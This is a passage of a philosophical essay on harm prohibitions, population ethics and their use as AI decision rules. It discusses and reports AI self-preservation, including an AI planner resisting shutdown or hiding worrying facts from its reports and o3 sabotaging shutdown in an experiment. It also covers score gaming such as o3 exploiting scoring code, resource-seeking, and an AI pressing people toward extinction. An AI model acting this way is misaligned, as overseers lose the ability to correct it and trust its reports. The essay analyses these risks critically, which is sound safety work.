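MacAskill and Mogensen prefer another response. The usual constraint doesn't forbid causing harm when the benefits are disproportionately large. Buying milk doesn't produce such benefits, but preventing a catastrophic pandemic or limiting climate change might. We can therefore avoid paralysis by dedicating our lives to improving the very long-term future. *The Paralysis Argument*, in its 2021 version, still presents this as the most promising response.

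In the example, an act would need an expected long-run benefit of more than 2,000 points to make up for the distant injuries. MacAskill and Mogensen quote an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that reducing existential risk, which includes the risk of human extinction, by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. If that figure is right, even a tiny reduction in the risk could outweigh the millions of deaths an act might cause.

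However, prolonging human history also gives people more time to harm one another. If harms count double, prolonging it is justified only if the benefits of a longer future are more than twice its harms. Someone who expects the future to contain a great deal of suffering might therefore have to stay at home after all.

The response also permits very little else. A trip to the cinema is permissible only if it helps us keep working for posterity. MacAskill and Mogensen accept this, and add that supporters of constraints may then have to give up the objection that consequentialism is too demanding. But their conclusion doesn't require us to maximize welfare. Working on pandemics and working on the climate could both bring enough benefit to be permissible, even if one would do more good, and sitting still is also permissible. Unruh's solution is much less demanding. Knowing that our acts will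 shape the future gives us some reason to help build institutions that reduce harm, but it doesn't require us to devote our lives to helping future people.

### Not knowing which future is better

Nobody can follow a rule that depends on how many injuries a drive will actually cause over several centuries. A usable rule would have to compare expected welfare, the average welfare of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. Greaves argues that everyday acts are easier to compare in this way. We have no more reason to think that driving will lead to some distant accident than that staying at home will. If we treat the two as equally likely, the accident adds nothing to the difference in expected welfare. The same is true of every other unforeseeable effect, so driving and staying at home tie, and the wide rule permits both.

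But then even a very small foreseeable effect can determine whether an act is permitted. Suppose the fuel burned on the way to the shop warms the climate slightly, with a total expected loss to future people of a hundredth of a point. A strict wide rule that protects only future people forbids the drive, although the shopping is worth 5 points to the driver. If the rule counts existing people too, as Meacham's does, it requires the drive. MacAskill makes a related point that if the reason against harming others is stronger than the reason for benefiting ourselves, we have to cut emissions below the level where harms and benefits balance, perhaps to zero.

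A margin would restore some freedom, but it is hard to say whether to apply it to each person's loss or to the total. If we ignore expected losses of less than one point per person, we may take half a point from each of a billion people. If we ignore total losses of less than ten points, the driver may go shopping, but almost every government decision will exceed the margin. MacAskill and Mogensen raise a similar problem for the philosopher James Lenman's view that we can ordinarily disregard effects we can't foresee. If "unforeseeable" means that an effect's probability is below some fixed threshold, we could disregard a risk of killing a million people whenever we could disregard an equally probable risk of killing one.

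Lenman also rejects the assumption that we should give two possibilities equal probability whenever we have no evidence favoring either. Suppose you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf and that each cover has a single color. The assumption seems to make the probability of a red book one half if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but one in ten if you list ten colors. Greaves thinks this puzzle gives us little reason to reject the assumption in simple cases like the drive, but agrees that we can't rely on it in more complex cases, where we have evidence on both sides and can't tell how to weigh it.

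A road to a remote town would bring jobs and medicine, but also pollution and accidents. Reasonable estimates of its total effect on future people might range from a loss of 50 points to a gain of 40. Building the road and leaving things as they are aren't equally good. If they were, one extra point of benefit would make the road better, but the estimates would still range from −49 to +41. If the rule forbids only options that are worse on every reasonable estimate, the planners may build the road or not. If it forbids any act that is worse on even one reasonable estimate, they must not build it, and inaction is again the only safe choice.

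*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails. If so, a drive to the shop may be more like building the road, and a hundredth of a point of expected climate damage would be too small to determine whether the drive is permissible.

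## A future with no people in it

A drive to the shop changes who will exist in two hundred years, but it probably has little effect on how many people will. Other choices affect how many people will exist, or whether anyone will. A future with no people always satisfies a wide prohibition on harm, because it contains nobody who could fare worse than a replacement. It is often the only future that satisfies the prohibition, even when everyone in the alternatives would be happy.

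Meacham gave an example in an online discussion of his Harm Minimizing View, which permits only the options that do the least harm. Suppose we can choose one of three futures, and people alive now will fare equally well in all of them.

| Future | Lifetime welfare | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| Equal | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| Empty | Nobody exists | 0 |

In the unequal future, the person with welfare 1 has a counterpart with welfare 2 in the equal future. In the equal future, one person with welfare 2 has a counterpart with welfare 3 in the unequal future. Each populated future therefore involves 1 unit of harm and the empty one involves none, so the Harm Minimizing View permits only the empty one. A strict ban has the same result, since each populated future leaves one person worse off than their counterpart. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's welfare would not change this, because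 each populated future would still involve 1 unit of harm.

When an empty future is available, a populated one is permissible only if it also harms nobody, which requires everyone in it to be at their peak. The peak counts never existing as 0, so nobody may have a life below 0. If all the populated futures are the same size, a permissible one must also be at least as good as the others at every rank, and none of the three energy policies meets this condition. If the government could also ensure that nobody existed in the distant future, both rules would therefore require it to do so, even though policy C would give two people good lives at welfare level 60.

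Meacham discusses one case in which we may create nobody and another in which we must. In the first, we can create nobody, two people with welfare 5 and 10, or the same two people with welfare 10 and 20. The last option gives both people the highest welfare available to them, so we may either choose it or create nobody. In the second case, we can create nobody, two people with welfare 5 and 10, or the same two people with welfare 6 and 9. Creating them does 1 unit of harm either way, so we must create nobody.

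He admits that this looks odd and tries to explain why. We could permissibly create the people at 5 and 10 if the only alternative were creating nobody, and the same goes for the people at 6 and 9. So we assume that both options stay permissible when all three are available. But the first case shows this assumption is unreliable, because creating people at 5 and 10 becomes wrong once we could create people at 10 and 20 instead.

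This explains how a permission can disappear when we gain an option, but not why it should disappear here. If we could give both people twice as much, doing so would answer their complaints. But when the options are 5 and 10 or 6 and 9, switching between them only moves the complaint to someone else, and we can avoid it only by creating nobody. People with good lives would presumably not want us to answer their complaints by not creating them. Campbell discusses such complaints, which the philosopher Joe Horton calls "backfiring objections", in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*.

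### Whether counterparts are to blame

Arden Koehler summarized Meacham's theory for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours and objected that it could require us to destroy the world. In Koehler's example, bombing the planet would take 20 points of welfare from each of six billion living people and 9 from each of another billion, for a total harm of 129 billion points. Not bombing it would lead to ten trillion happy future people and a trillion whose lives were slightly worse than nothing, at −1 each. The theory doesn't let the happy lives offset the harm to the unhappy ones, so not bombing does a trillion points of harm. Because this is more than the harm from bombing, the theory requires us to bomb the planet.

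Meacham replied that this example raises other objections, such as to killing people without their consent. He proposed a version without killing, in which we can create either seven billion people at −10 or about eleven trillion people, most with great lives and about a trillion at −1. The Harm Minimizing View requires the first option. Meacham leaned toward the second but didn't find the view's verdict very bad. Others may find it worse, since everyone in the required future is miserable.

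Michelle Hutchinson, who reviewed Koehler's summary, pointed out that the problem arises even if all future people would be happy. Welfare could usually be distributed among them more equally or less equally. If so, each way leaves somebody with less welfare than they could have had, and it is almost never permissible to create any of them. Hutchinson blamed the counterpart relation, because other views on which only effects on particular people matter seem to let us create happy people freely.

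Meacham answered with the example of the unequal, equal and empty futures. Suppose the same three people exist in both populated futures, and we compare each person only with themselves. One has 1 instead of 2 in the unequal future, and another has 2 instead of 3 in the equal one. The harms are the same as before, so comparing people by ordinary identity also leaves only the empty future.

We could avoid this by comparing only people who already exist. All three futures would then be permissible. But, as Meacham noted, it would also be permissible to give a child a life barely worth living when we could have given the same child a great life without making anyone else worse off.

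Meacham is right that the result can arise without a wide comparison, but Hutchinson is right about how often it arises. Two policies that affect the distant future will almost always lead to different people existing. On a narrow view, there is no shortfall between them, while on a wide view there is one in nearly every choice between populated futures.

Koehler suggested that Meacham could deny that we ever choose among three futures at once, since real choices are always between doing something and not doing it. With only two options, choosing a future of happy people over an empty one harms no one. But this reply could undermine Meacham's solutions to other puzzles, which depend on comparing three options at once.

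Meacham also argues that a couple deciding whether to have a child needn't worry about the harm that might follow, because remaining childless changes the future too, and there is no reason to expect it to lead to less harm. This argument works for one couple because their choice leaves the world populated, but it doesn't work for a choice that would prevent everyone's descendants from existing.

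Ending humanity would usually be bad for people alive now, which counts against it to some extent on the Harm Minimizing View. But future people could easily outnumber those alive now. Suppose that having no more children would leave each of eight billion living people 5 points worse off, for a total harm of 40 billion points. If the least harmful populated future left its people 1 point below their peaks on average, it would do more harm than the empty future if it contained more than 40 billion people. A strict ban on harm would forbid all of these options, since in this case even the empty future would harm the living.

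Parfit describes a case in which extinction would even be good for the living. We discover how to live for a thousand years, but doing so makes us unable to have children, and everyone chooses the long life. Any future with descendants would leave living people far worse off than they could have been, so the Harm Minimizing View requires us to let humanity end, however good our descendants' lives would have been.

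### When existing counts as a benefit

Parfit thinks choosing the long lives would probably make things go very much worse, and would be wrong. On his Wide Principle, a life worth living benefits the person who has it. The long lives would benefit us much less than humanity's survival would benefit the many people who could live in the next million or billion years.

This reverses the ranking of Meacham's three futures, since the populated ones each provide 6 points of benefit and the empty one provides none. It also tends to favor futures with more people. Suppose we add a fourth future, in which a hundred people each have a welfare of 1.

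| Future | Harm | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal (1, 2, 3) | 1 | 6 |
| Equal (2, 2, 2) | 1 | 6 |
| A hundred people at 1 | 4 | 100 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 |

In the crowded future, three people have counterparts in the smaller ones, with peaks of 3, 2 and 2, and they fall short of those peaks by 4 points in total. The other 97 people have no counterparts and do no harm by existing. The Harm Minimizing View still requires the empty future, while a rule that required the greatest total benefit would choose the crowded one, even though both rules compare possible people with one another and require the best score.

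Parfit had noticed that the second rule leads to the claim that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than any smaller population, however happy, because its total welfare would be greater. He called this claim the Repugnant Conclusion. He originally rejected wide principles because he thought they implied it.

In his 2017 essay, Parfit instead distinguishes between two ways in which an outcome can benefit people more. His Wide Dual Principle says that an outcome is in one way better if it gives people a greater total benefit, and in another way better if it benefits each person more. To set inequality aside, he compares populations in which everyone has the same welfare.

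Some comparisons are then easy. A given number of people at welfare level 100 is better than twice as many at 50, because the total is the same and each person has more. Twice as many people at 100 is better still, because each person has as much and the total is greater. A population at 100 is harder to compare with one twice as large at 75, because the larger one has a higher total but each person in it has less.

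In discussing the Repugnant Conclusion, Parfit compares a million people at welfare level 1,000 with a hundred billion people at level 1. The larger population has a hundred times the total welfare, but each person in the smaller one has a thousand times as much. He thinks the difference per person matters more, so that the smaller population is better.

Whether this stops the Repugnant Conclusion depends on how we combine the two considerations. If we multiply the total by each person's welfare, the million people score a trillion and the hundred billion score only a hundred billion, as Parfit would want. But more than a trillion people at 1 would outscore the million at 1,000. To avoid the conclusion altogether, we have to say that no number of extra people can make up for a great enough loss in the quality of each life. Parfit believes this, but treats it as a further belief and admits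 that the Wide Dual Principle might still be a premise in stronger arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion.

The principle also only ranks outcomes. If we turned it into a ban on bringing about any outcome worse than the best available, it would require the best possible combination of population size and quality of life. This would rule out an empty future whenever we could create people with good lives, but it would be a maximizing rule.

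### How an AI might reach the same conclusion

A person whose moral theory implies that humanity should end will probably doubt the theory, but an AI might not. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that AI systems following standard deontological principles need not be especially safe, even though those principles put much weight on avoiding harm.

The argument starts from two asymmetries that many deontologists accept. The reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them, and the reasons against creating bad lives are much stronger than any reasons for creating good ones. The philosopher David Benatar uses a version of the second asymmetry to argue that procreation is wrong, but he also assumes that most lives are very bad. D’Alessandro shows that the first asymmetry makes this assumption unnecessary:

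1. Procreation causes someone to exist who will experience both pains and pleasures.
2. Causing pains is a way of harming, and causing pleasures is a way of benefiting.
3. A harmful act is wrong unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
4. The expected benefits of being created are not dramatically greater than the harms.
5. So procreation is wrong.

For example, suppose a life contains 80 points of happiness and 20 of suffering, so it is well worth living. If harms count five times as much as benefits, the suffering weighs 100 and creating the person is wrong. An AI that weighed harms this way would reach that conclusion if it counted every pain as a harm done by whoever created the sufferer, though someone could object that parents don't harm their children merely by giving them lives with some pain in them. The paralysis argument also counts against creating people,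 since it counts against almost any act that changes who will exist.

An agent-relative rule seems to limit the danger, because an AI that must not create people itself could refuse to help with procreation, or shut itself down, without interfering with anyone else. D'Alessandro describes two ways this protection could fail.

One involves the AI's own future acts. It might expect people to use it, or a later version of it, to settle the galaxy or create huge numbers of digital minds. If it had to minimize its own violations over time, as some philosophers think people should, it could decide to disable about 10 billion people now to avoid helping to create 10²³ or more later. If it also had to avoid committing any violation along the way, it could not kill anyone, but D'Alessandro suggests it might consider nonlethal sterilization permissible. It might also resist replacement by a more obedient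 successor if it regarded the successor as its future self or felt responsible for it as a parent does for a child.

The other involves the AI's preferences about what other people do. Even if its duties concern only its own conduct, it may think it better that fewer people commit serious wrongs. It could then try to reduce procreation by permissible means, such as persuasion. A highly persuasive AI might need to convince only a small group of leaders. D'Alessandro argues that extinction could be a tragedy even if people chose it, because they would have chosen it under pressure from a powerful and highly motivated persuader.

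Persuasion is a more plausible danger than forced sterilization. Sterilizing people against their will violates the rights of people who already exist, so most deontological theories would forbid it, and an AI would have to interpret its rules very strangely to conclude that it was allowed. But few of these theories forbid arguing for a moral conclusion, and D'Alessandro points out that it is hard to say where skilled argument becomes manipulation.

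D'Alessandro's argument doesn't require a wide comparison. It depends on the balance of good and bad within each life, so it would lose its force if future lives contained almost no suffering. A wide prohibition would still be a problem in that case, because one good future could still differ from another. People at welfare levels of 1,001, 1,002 and 1,003 might never suffer, yet the person at 1,001 would be worse off than a counterpart at 1,002 in a more equal future.

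### Forbidding extinction

The obvious repair is to add a separate ban on ending humanity, which rules out the empty future in Meacham's example. The Harm Minimizing View then permits both of the other futures, since they involve equal harm, but a strict ban on harming people forbids both and leaves no permissible option.

The ban on extinction also doesn't stop the rule from favoring very small populations. Suppose we could create a single person at 2. Meacham's theory pairs them with the person at 1 in the unequal future and with someone at 2 in the equal future, so 2 is the highest welfare they have in any option. Creating only this person therefore does no harm, and the Harm Minimizing View requires us to choose it over either future with three people. To prevent this, the ban would have to specify a minimum population, and the rule might then favor populations of that minimum size.

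D'Alessandro describes further problems with adding strict safety rules to an AI's moral principles. An AI forbidden to do anything with a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe might be unable to do anything at all. If it may take risks below some threshold, we have to choose the threshold and also tell it which option to prefer when all of them exceed it. A safety rule may also contradict the principles it is meant to restrain. An AI with an absolute duty not to discourage procreation would have no consistent way to act if it believed that discouraging procreation was the only way to avoid terrible harm.

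The paper also suggests weakening the asymmetry. If harms count only twice as much as benefits, creating the life with 80 points of happiness and 20 of suffering becomes permissible, because the suffering weighs only 40. But the closer the two weights get, the more the theory resembles consequentialism. Changing the weights also wouldn't help with a wide prohibition if benefits to people who would not otherwise exist can't make up for others' shortfalls.

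### Permitting good lives

We could instead add a general permission to create anyone whose life would be worth living. This would make both populated futures permissible, but it would also permit Clare to conceive the child who will die at forty, so we would lose the verdict that motivated the wide comparison.

Thornley's *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance* explains a more limited proposal by the philosopher Abelard Podgorski. When we compare two options, people who would be worse off under one have complaints against it. But if that option also creates people with good lives who would not exist under the other, their welfare helps to offset those complaints. If we combine this proposal with counterparts, none of Meacham's three futures defeats another, because the complaints against the two populated futures are equal and nobody in either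 has a complaint about existing. We may therefore choose any of the three.

Thornley objects that Podgorski's theory goes wrong when we add a worse option. Suppose we can create Amy at 100, or create Amy at 0 and Bobby at 2. Amy's complaint about losing 100 points far outweighs Bobby's answer, so we should create Amy alone. But if we could also create Bobby alone at 1, the theory permits us to create both. It rules out an option only if another option defeats both that option and everything that option defeats. Creating both defeats creating Bobby alone, because Bobby would have 2 instead of 1, but creating Amy alone doesn't defeat creating Bobby alone, because no one exists in both outcomes.

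A wide comparison removes this problem because it treats Bobby at 1 as worse off than his replacement, Amy at 100. Creating Amy alone then defeats both of the other options. So letting good lives answer complaints is a promising way to keep the wide comparison and permit populated futures. But this approach restores little freedom among futures of the same size. Everyone in them has a counterpart, so there are no extra lives to answer complaints, and an option with higher total welfare always defeats one with lower total welfare.

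### Comparing only populated futures

The last repair is to compare only populated futures with one another and treat having no future people as a separate, permissible option. Among the energy policies, the Harm Minimizing View would then permit either policy C or having no future people.

Michael McDermott's theory, which Campbell discusses, has the same result if we apply it to counterparts. On this theory, a person can reasonably object to an option only if another option would be better for them and do less total harm. The person who would have had 70 under B can't object to C, because B does more harm than C. But someone can object to A and B, since C is better for them and does less harm. In general, when all the populated futures are the same size, the theory permits the government to create no one, but requires it to maximize total welfare if it creates anyone.

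Campbell objects that McDermott's theory can also permit us to create only a miserable person when we could create only happy people. Suppose we can create Ella alone at −9, create Ella and Fred both at 1, or create Ella at −10 and Fred at 1,000. The second option harms Fred by 999, because he could have had 1,000. Creating Ella alone harms her by only 10. She can't reasonably object to her miserable life, because the option that would make her happy does more total harm.

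Campbell proves that this is part of a wider difficulty. Any theory that always permits options that harm nobody must have at least one of four drawbacks. It requires us to avoid creating some good lives merely because they could be better, permits us to create miserable people instead of happy ones, permits unlimited harm, or sometimes forbids every option. The proof holds whether or not we compare different possible people, so a theory can't avoid the result by adding or removing the wide comparison.

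Comparing all populated futures also doesn't solve the problem of very small populations, since creating the single person at 2 still does less harm than creating any group of three. We can solve it by comparing only futures with the same number of people. The rule would then let us decide how many people there will be, but require the highest total welfare for that number. However, it would also permit some choices that seem clearly wrong. Suppose Clare can conceive one child now who will live to forty, or wait two months and have twins who will both live to eighty. The two options create different numbers of people, so the rule doesn't compare them and permits her to conceive now.

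## An AI agent forbidden to leave future people worse off than they could have been

Clare has to apply a wide prohibition once, but an AI whose everyday decisions affected who would be born would have to apply it constantly, and might do so far more thoroughly than any person.

Suppose a regional government puts a highly capable AI in charge of its water supply, roads and housing. Different people will live in the region a century from now under each plan, but there will be 100,000 of them in any case. The AI's instructions include a wide prohibition with the most demanding baseline: "Leave no future resident worse off than a replacement would have been under the best available plan." So far it has found four options. Within each option, all the residents would be as well off as one another, so the rule permits at least one option, whereas it forbade all the energy policies.

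| Option | Welfare of each resident | Shortfall from the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Build nothing | 55 | 18 |
| Repair the old pipes | 68 | 5 |
| Dig a reservoir | 72 | 1 |
| Build a new town | 73 | 0 |

The rule permits only the new town, and that permission is temporary, because the AI may find a fifth option. Suppose it expects another week of searching to turn up a plan worth an extra 0.01 points to each resident, or 1,000 points in total, while the residents would lose 200 points in total from a week's delay. The AI then has to keep searching. If the expected gain halves every week, it falls below the loss from delay in the fourth week, and the AI can start building.

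So the AI can finish its search and still have work to do. After people move in, it could check the water pressure once more. A check that raises each resident's expected welfare by a millionth of a point adds a tenth of a point in total. If the check burdens nobody, the rule requires it, and then requires the next one. Under a rule that only set a minimum welfare of 60, the AI could repair the pipes, confirm that they worked and stop.

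More resources would always help too. With twice the budget, the AI could carry out every plan it could before, along with some new ones, so its best plan would be at least as good. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that systems pursuing almost any goal have reason to gather resources and protect themselves. Under the best-available rule, the AI would always have this reason, because no fixed level of welfare would satisfy the rule. If the rule protects only future residents, it wouldn't stop the AI from taking money from today's hospitals.

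The AI couldn't comply by destroying its own tools until only one plan was left. Having fewer options would lower the baseline it had to meet, but destroying the tools would itself leave residents worse off than another act would have done. A better fix is to define "available" as what the AI can do with the budget and authority that the government has given it. That removes most of the pressure to acquire more, though the definition of its authority is then restraining the AI, rather than the ban on harm.

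### Accepting shutdown

Suppose the AI has begun work on the new town when officials decide to switch it off and repair the old pipes instead. The AI expects their decision to leave each resident 5 points worse off, a total of 500,000 points. If the rule covers what the AI allows as well as what it does, the AI would violate the rule by accepting the shutdown.

An AI that doubted its own forecasts might still accept the shutdown. The officials may know that the ground under the new town is unstable, in which case residents there would have a welfare of only 53. If the AI gives this a probability of *q*, the expected welfare from continuing is 73 − 20*q*, compared with 68 if it lets the officials take over. It should therefore accept the shutdown if *q* is above 25%, but it has to resist if *q* is any lower. It also has reason to prevent a shutdown order from being given, for example by omitting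 anything from its reports that might worry the officials. Its obedience depends on its confidence in its own judgement, yet the officials want an off switch because that judgement may be wrong.

Adding a margin to the rule doesn't solve this. If shortfalls of up to 10 points are permissible, the AI may let the officials take over when they intend to repair the pipes. But if they intend to build nothing, residents will be 18 points worse off, so the AI has to resist again. A rule that covers only what the AI does itself works better, because stopping is then always permissible.

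Permission to stop isn't enough, since the AI may still prefer to continue. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) therefore proposes two duties: not to interfere with the shutdown button, and to comply when somebody presses it. A more common approach tries to make an AI indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. This is a delicate balance, because even a slight preference for either outcome gives the AI a reason to bring it about. Barrington's AI can want to keep working, as long as its duties take priority. It would also have a motive to look for loopholes, so developers would have to specify the duties precisely and train them in reliably.

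A 2025 experiment gives this some support. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risky AI behavior, gave OpenAI's model o3 a series of simple math problems. Partway through, a message warned o3 that the computer would shut down if it asked for the next problem. In 79 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the shutdown. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown reduced sabotage to 7 of 100 runs. The higher rate may partly reflect ambiguity, because o3 had been told to finish the problems but not which instruction took priority. OpenAI has since replaced o3, so these rates don't describe its present models.

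### Maximizing a flawed measure

The AI in these examples knows how well each plan would turn out, apart from some uncertainty about unstable ground. A real AI would have to estimate welfare from things it could record, such as incomes, hospital visits and survey answers. If it picked the plan with the highest estimate, it would tend to favor plans whose welfare it had overestimated, as well as plans that were actually good.

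Suppose the AI compares 1,000 plans. Their true values and the errors in its estimates follow independent bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. The top-rated plan will then typically look about 23 points better than average but actually be about 11.5 points better. The plan will fall short of the AI's estimate, but the AI will still have done well by maximizing.

The danger comes from plans that score far too high on the measure. If the AI treats hospital visits as a sign of illness, a plan to close the hospitals will look excellent. Suppose this plan appears to be 60 points better than average but is really 40 points worse. An AI that picks the plan with the highest estimate out of 1,000 will almost certainly choose it. Researchers call this over-optimization, which means pushing a measure so high that the thing it was supposed to track stops improving or gets worse.

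Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied over-optimization in language models at OpenAI in 2022. They used reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers. One large reward model stood in for human judgement, and the researchers trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimized answers to score highly on an imitation. The imitation's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and later fell. When they generated many answers and kept the one that the imitation scored highest, the large model's score followed this formula:

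score = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far the selection has moved from the language model's ordinary answers, and α and β depend on the imitation. The score peaks when *d* is α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger imitations with more training data did better.

Models doing practical work behaved similarly. In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported that o3 had exploited flaws in the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In one, it was supposed to write a faster program but instead found and returned the answer that the scoring code had already calculated. On a broader set of software tasks, METR found such behavior in 8 of 1,087 attempts. METR thought the difference was partly because o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks.

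None of these models was following a moral rule, and a test score is a much cruder measure than a serious estimate of human welfare. The results support only the narrower claim that a system searching hard for a high score can find ways to get one without doing what people wanted. The regional planner resembles o3 on the research tasks in one respect, since it would have full access to the method it used to estimate welfare.

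A side constraint can also rely on a flawed measure of welfare. If the AI may not leave anyone below 60, it might approve the plan to close the hospitals because it estimates people's welfare under that plan at 85. But the constraint gives it no particular reason to choose that plan over the many others that pass, whereas the maximizing rule does.

### Stopping at "good enough"

One response is to limit how hard the AI optimizes. An AI that "satisfices" accepts any plan above some standard, say 10 points better than average. About 80 of the 1,000 plans would appear to meet this standard, including the plan to close the hospitals. If the AI chose among them at random, it would pick the hospital plan about one time in 80, and its choice would on average be about 6 points better than an average plan.

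This gives up some welfare when the measure is sound, because the maximizer would then have gained 11.5 points. It also depends on choosing at random. An AI told only to find a plan above the standard could take the first one it found, and if it considered radical plans first, that might be closing the hospitals.

The mathematician Jessica Taylor proposed a "quantilizer", which picks at random from the top fraction of the options. If it picks from the top 8%, a bad plan can be at most 12.5 times as likely as in a random draw from all the options. This guarantee is useful if bad plans are rare and do limited damage. If one in a million plans would kill everyone, a chance of up to 12.5 in a million may still be too high.

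Developers could also cap the score, so that the AI gets no credit beyond 10 points. But the AI can't be certain that a plan will reach the cap. If one more check raises the probability from 99% to 99.9%, it also raises the expected score, so the AI has as much reason as before to keep working and to avoid being switched off.

None of these methods changes whether the prohibition permits the outcome. An AI that satisfices under the best-available rule still breaks that rule by digging the reservoir. If the developers are happy with the reservoir, they should use a rule that permits it.

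### Harm compared with a default

Computer scientists have proposed definitions of harm that an AI could use in its calculations, and these don't have to compare every outcome with the best one available.

Jonathan Richens and two colleagues published a definition in 2022 that uses a default action. An AI's action harms someone to the extent that they would have fared better if it had taken the default action instead. The AI then chooses the action with the highest value of:

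expected benefit − λ × expected harm

The number λ sets how much extra weight harm gets. In their medical example, half of all untreated patients recover. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% but kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Either way, 80% survive. But half of the patients the second treatment kills would have recovered without it, so it harms 10% of all patients, while the first harms nobody.

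To apply this to the region, we have to treat a replacement as if they were the same person. If the default is to build nothing, none of the four options harms anyone. If the default is to repair the pipes, as a competent human planner might do, building nothing harms each resident by 13 points and the other options harm no one.

The choice of default changes what counts as harm, but the AI chooses the new town either way, because that option has the highest expected benefit and does no harm. The formula penalizes harm but still permits only the option with the top score. To give the AI some freedom, the developers would have to forbid harm separately and drop the instruction to maximize what remains.

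In the medical example, the allergic deaths also no longer count as harm when the choice of treatment changes who exists. We can't then ask whether a particular patient would have recovered untreated. If we compare the two populations by rank, from best off to worst off, 80 in every 100 survive with the second treatment and 50 in every 100 with none, so nobody who gets the treatment fares worse than the person at the same rank in the untreated population.

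Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, also in 2022, used a default level of welfare instead of a default action. Roughly, they say an act harms someone if it causes them to end up below that level when an alternative would have left them better off. The table compares several defaults.

| Baseline | Options that do no harm |
|---|---|
| The best available option | New town |
| Default action: build nothing | All four |
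| Default action: repair the pipes | Repair, reservoir, new town |
| Default welfare of 60 | Repair, reservoir, new town |
| Default welfare of 70 | Reservoir, new town |
| Default welfare of 80 | New town |

With a default of 80, every option leaves residents below the standard. Only the new town does not count as harming them, because nothing better was available. A default that no option can meet therefore makes this definition work like the best-available rule. If a region became poorer, this could happen without anybody changing the AI's instructions, because plans that used to meet the standard would now fall below it.

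### Absolute bans under risk

A developer might want the AI to treat some prohibitions as absolute, so that no benefit could justify breaking them. This is difficult because nearly everything the AI does carries some risk, as the drive to the shop does.

Barrington deals with this by giving each act two scores. The first measures how well the AI would keep its duties, and the second measures the value of the results. The AI rounds each act's expected duty score, so that small enough risks count as zero. It then compares the rounded scores and uses the second score only to break ties.

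For example, suppose the AI rounds expected killings to the nearest thousandth. An act with a one in ten million chance of killing one person rounds to zero, so the AI may do it if the results are good enough. An act with the same chance of killing a billion people has an expected toll of 100, which rounding doesn't remove. A fixed probability threshold would treat the two alike, which was the objection to Lenman's view. Rounding also helps when every option is dangerous. If one of two risky acts is very slightly riskier but would cure billions of headaches, their expected killings will usually round to the same number, so the AI may choose the act that cures the headaches.

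Rounding small risks to zero can violate the "sure thing principle", which holds that if you ought to do something whichever way an uncertain fact turns out, you ought to do it. In one of Barrington's cases, Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers has a bullet in it. If that chamber comes up, firing will kill Amber but save many other people. Otherwise, firing will only frighten her. Ronnie shouldn't fire if he knows the bullet is next, because he has a duty not to kill, or if he knows it isn't, because he has no reason to frighten her. Yet if a 1% risk is small enough to round to zero, he should fire when he doesn't know, because he might save many lives. An agent who maximizes expected value never violates the principle. Barrington argues that an AI with absolute duties would nevertheless not be prone to irrational behavior, and that its environment wouldn't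 push it into becoming a maximizer.

Barrington's main argument for absolute bans is that an AI disposed to do something terrible has probably been trained wrongly. Suppose we initially think there is a one in a billion chance that we would want an AI to kill millions of innocent people, and a one in a thousand chance that training has wrongly disposed it to do so. If we then discover that it is disposed to kill them, the odds are about a million to one that its training went wrong. A ban is therefore very likely to improve the AI's behavior, even if killing millions could be right in principle. The ban would also help an AI that learns by trial and error in the real world, where some experiments are too dangerous to try even once.

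The argument works for acts we can recognize as almost certainly wrong. It does not support an absolute version of the planner's rule, because digging a reservoir that leaves people one point worse off than under the best plan is not a sign that the AI is broken. If that rule took absolute priority, the AI would have to build the new town even if the reservoir would save today's residents enormous sums. Ordinary welfare maximization would at least take those savings into account.

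Rounding would soften the rule. The total shortfall is 500,000 points for repairing the pipes, 100,000 for the reservoir and 0 for the new town. If the AI rounds to the nearest 300,000, the reservoir and the new town tie at 0, and it can consider the cost. A reservoir shortfall of 149,000 would also round down to 0, but one of 151,000 would round up to 300,000, and no saving could then justify choosing the reservoir. Barrington accepts sharp cutoffs like this because an AI that always let benefits justify a little more risk would be maximizing expected value. The AI would also have to keep track of the risks it had already taken, or it could divide one forbidden act into many permissible ones.

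Another of Barrington's examples is a bigger problem for a wide prohibition. Future technology might create "super-beneficiaries", beings that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do. Suppose the resources that make a hundred humans happy could make a million of these beings ten times happier. An AI that maximizes welfare would see replacing humanity as an improvement. We could try to train it to believe that humans are more valuable, but it might find evidence against this belief, or draw strange conclusions from it, such as that human DNA is what matters. Barrington prefers an AI that knows the super-beneficiaries would be happier but has a duty not to bring about the replacement.

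The planner's rule, by contrast, requires the AI to fill the region with super-beneficiaries if they count as possible replacements for the region's future residents, because every human child is then worse off than someone who could have existed instead. The AI's developers wanted it to protect the people who would live there. They could limit replacements to humans, but they would have to think of this in advance.

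D'Alessandro has more general doubts about relying on an AI's morality for safety. Before trusting a supposedly moral AI, we would need confidence that we had chosen the right principles, that training had instilled them, that the AI could apply them to particular cases, and that it could approximate them when it couldn't work out exact answers. If these four conditions are independent and each has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is only about 81%. In the shutdown example, an AI that put its own chance of error at 19% would still resist, since it accepts shutdown only when that chance is above 25%.

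D'Alessandro therefore thinks that safety should take priority over morality when there is a serious risk of catastrophe. One reason is that extinction is permanent, while people can usually reverse a safety measure. This view fits well with a few absolute duties of the kind Barrington recommends, including the duty to accept shutdown. It gives much less support to making safety depend on comparing all possible futures, because errors in the AI's moral principles or forecasts would then affect everything it did.

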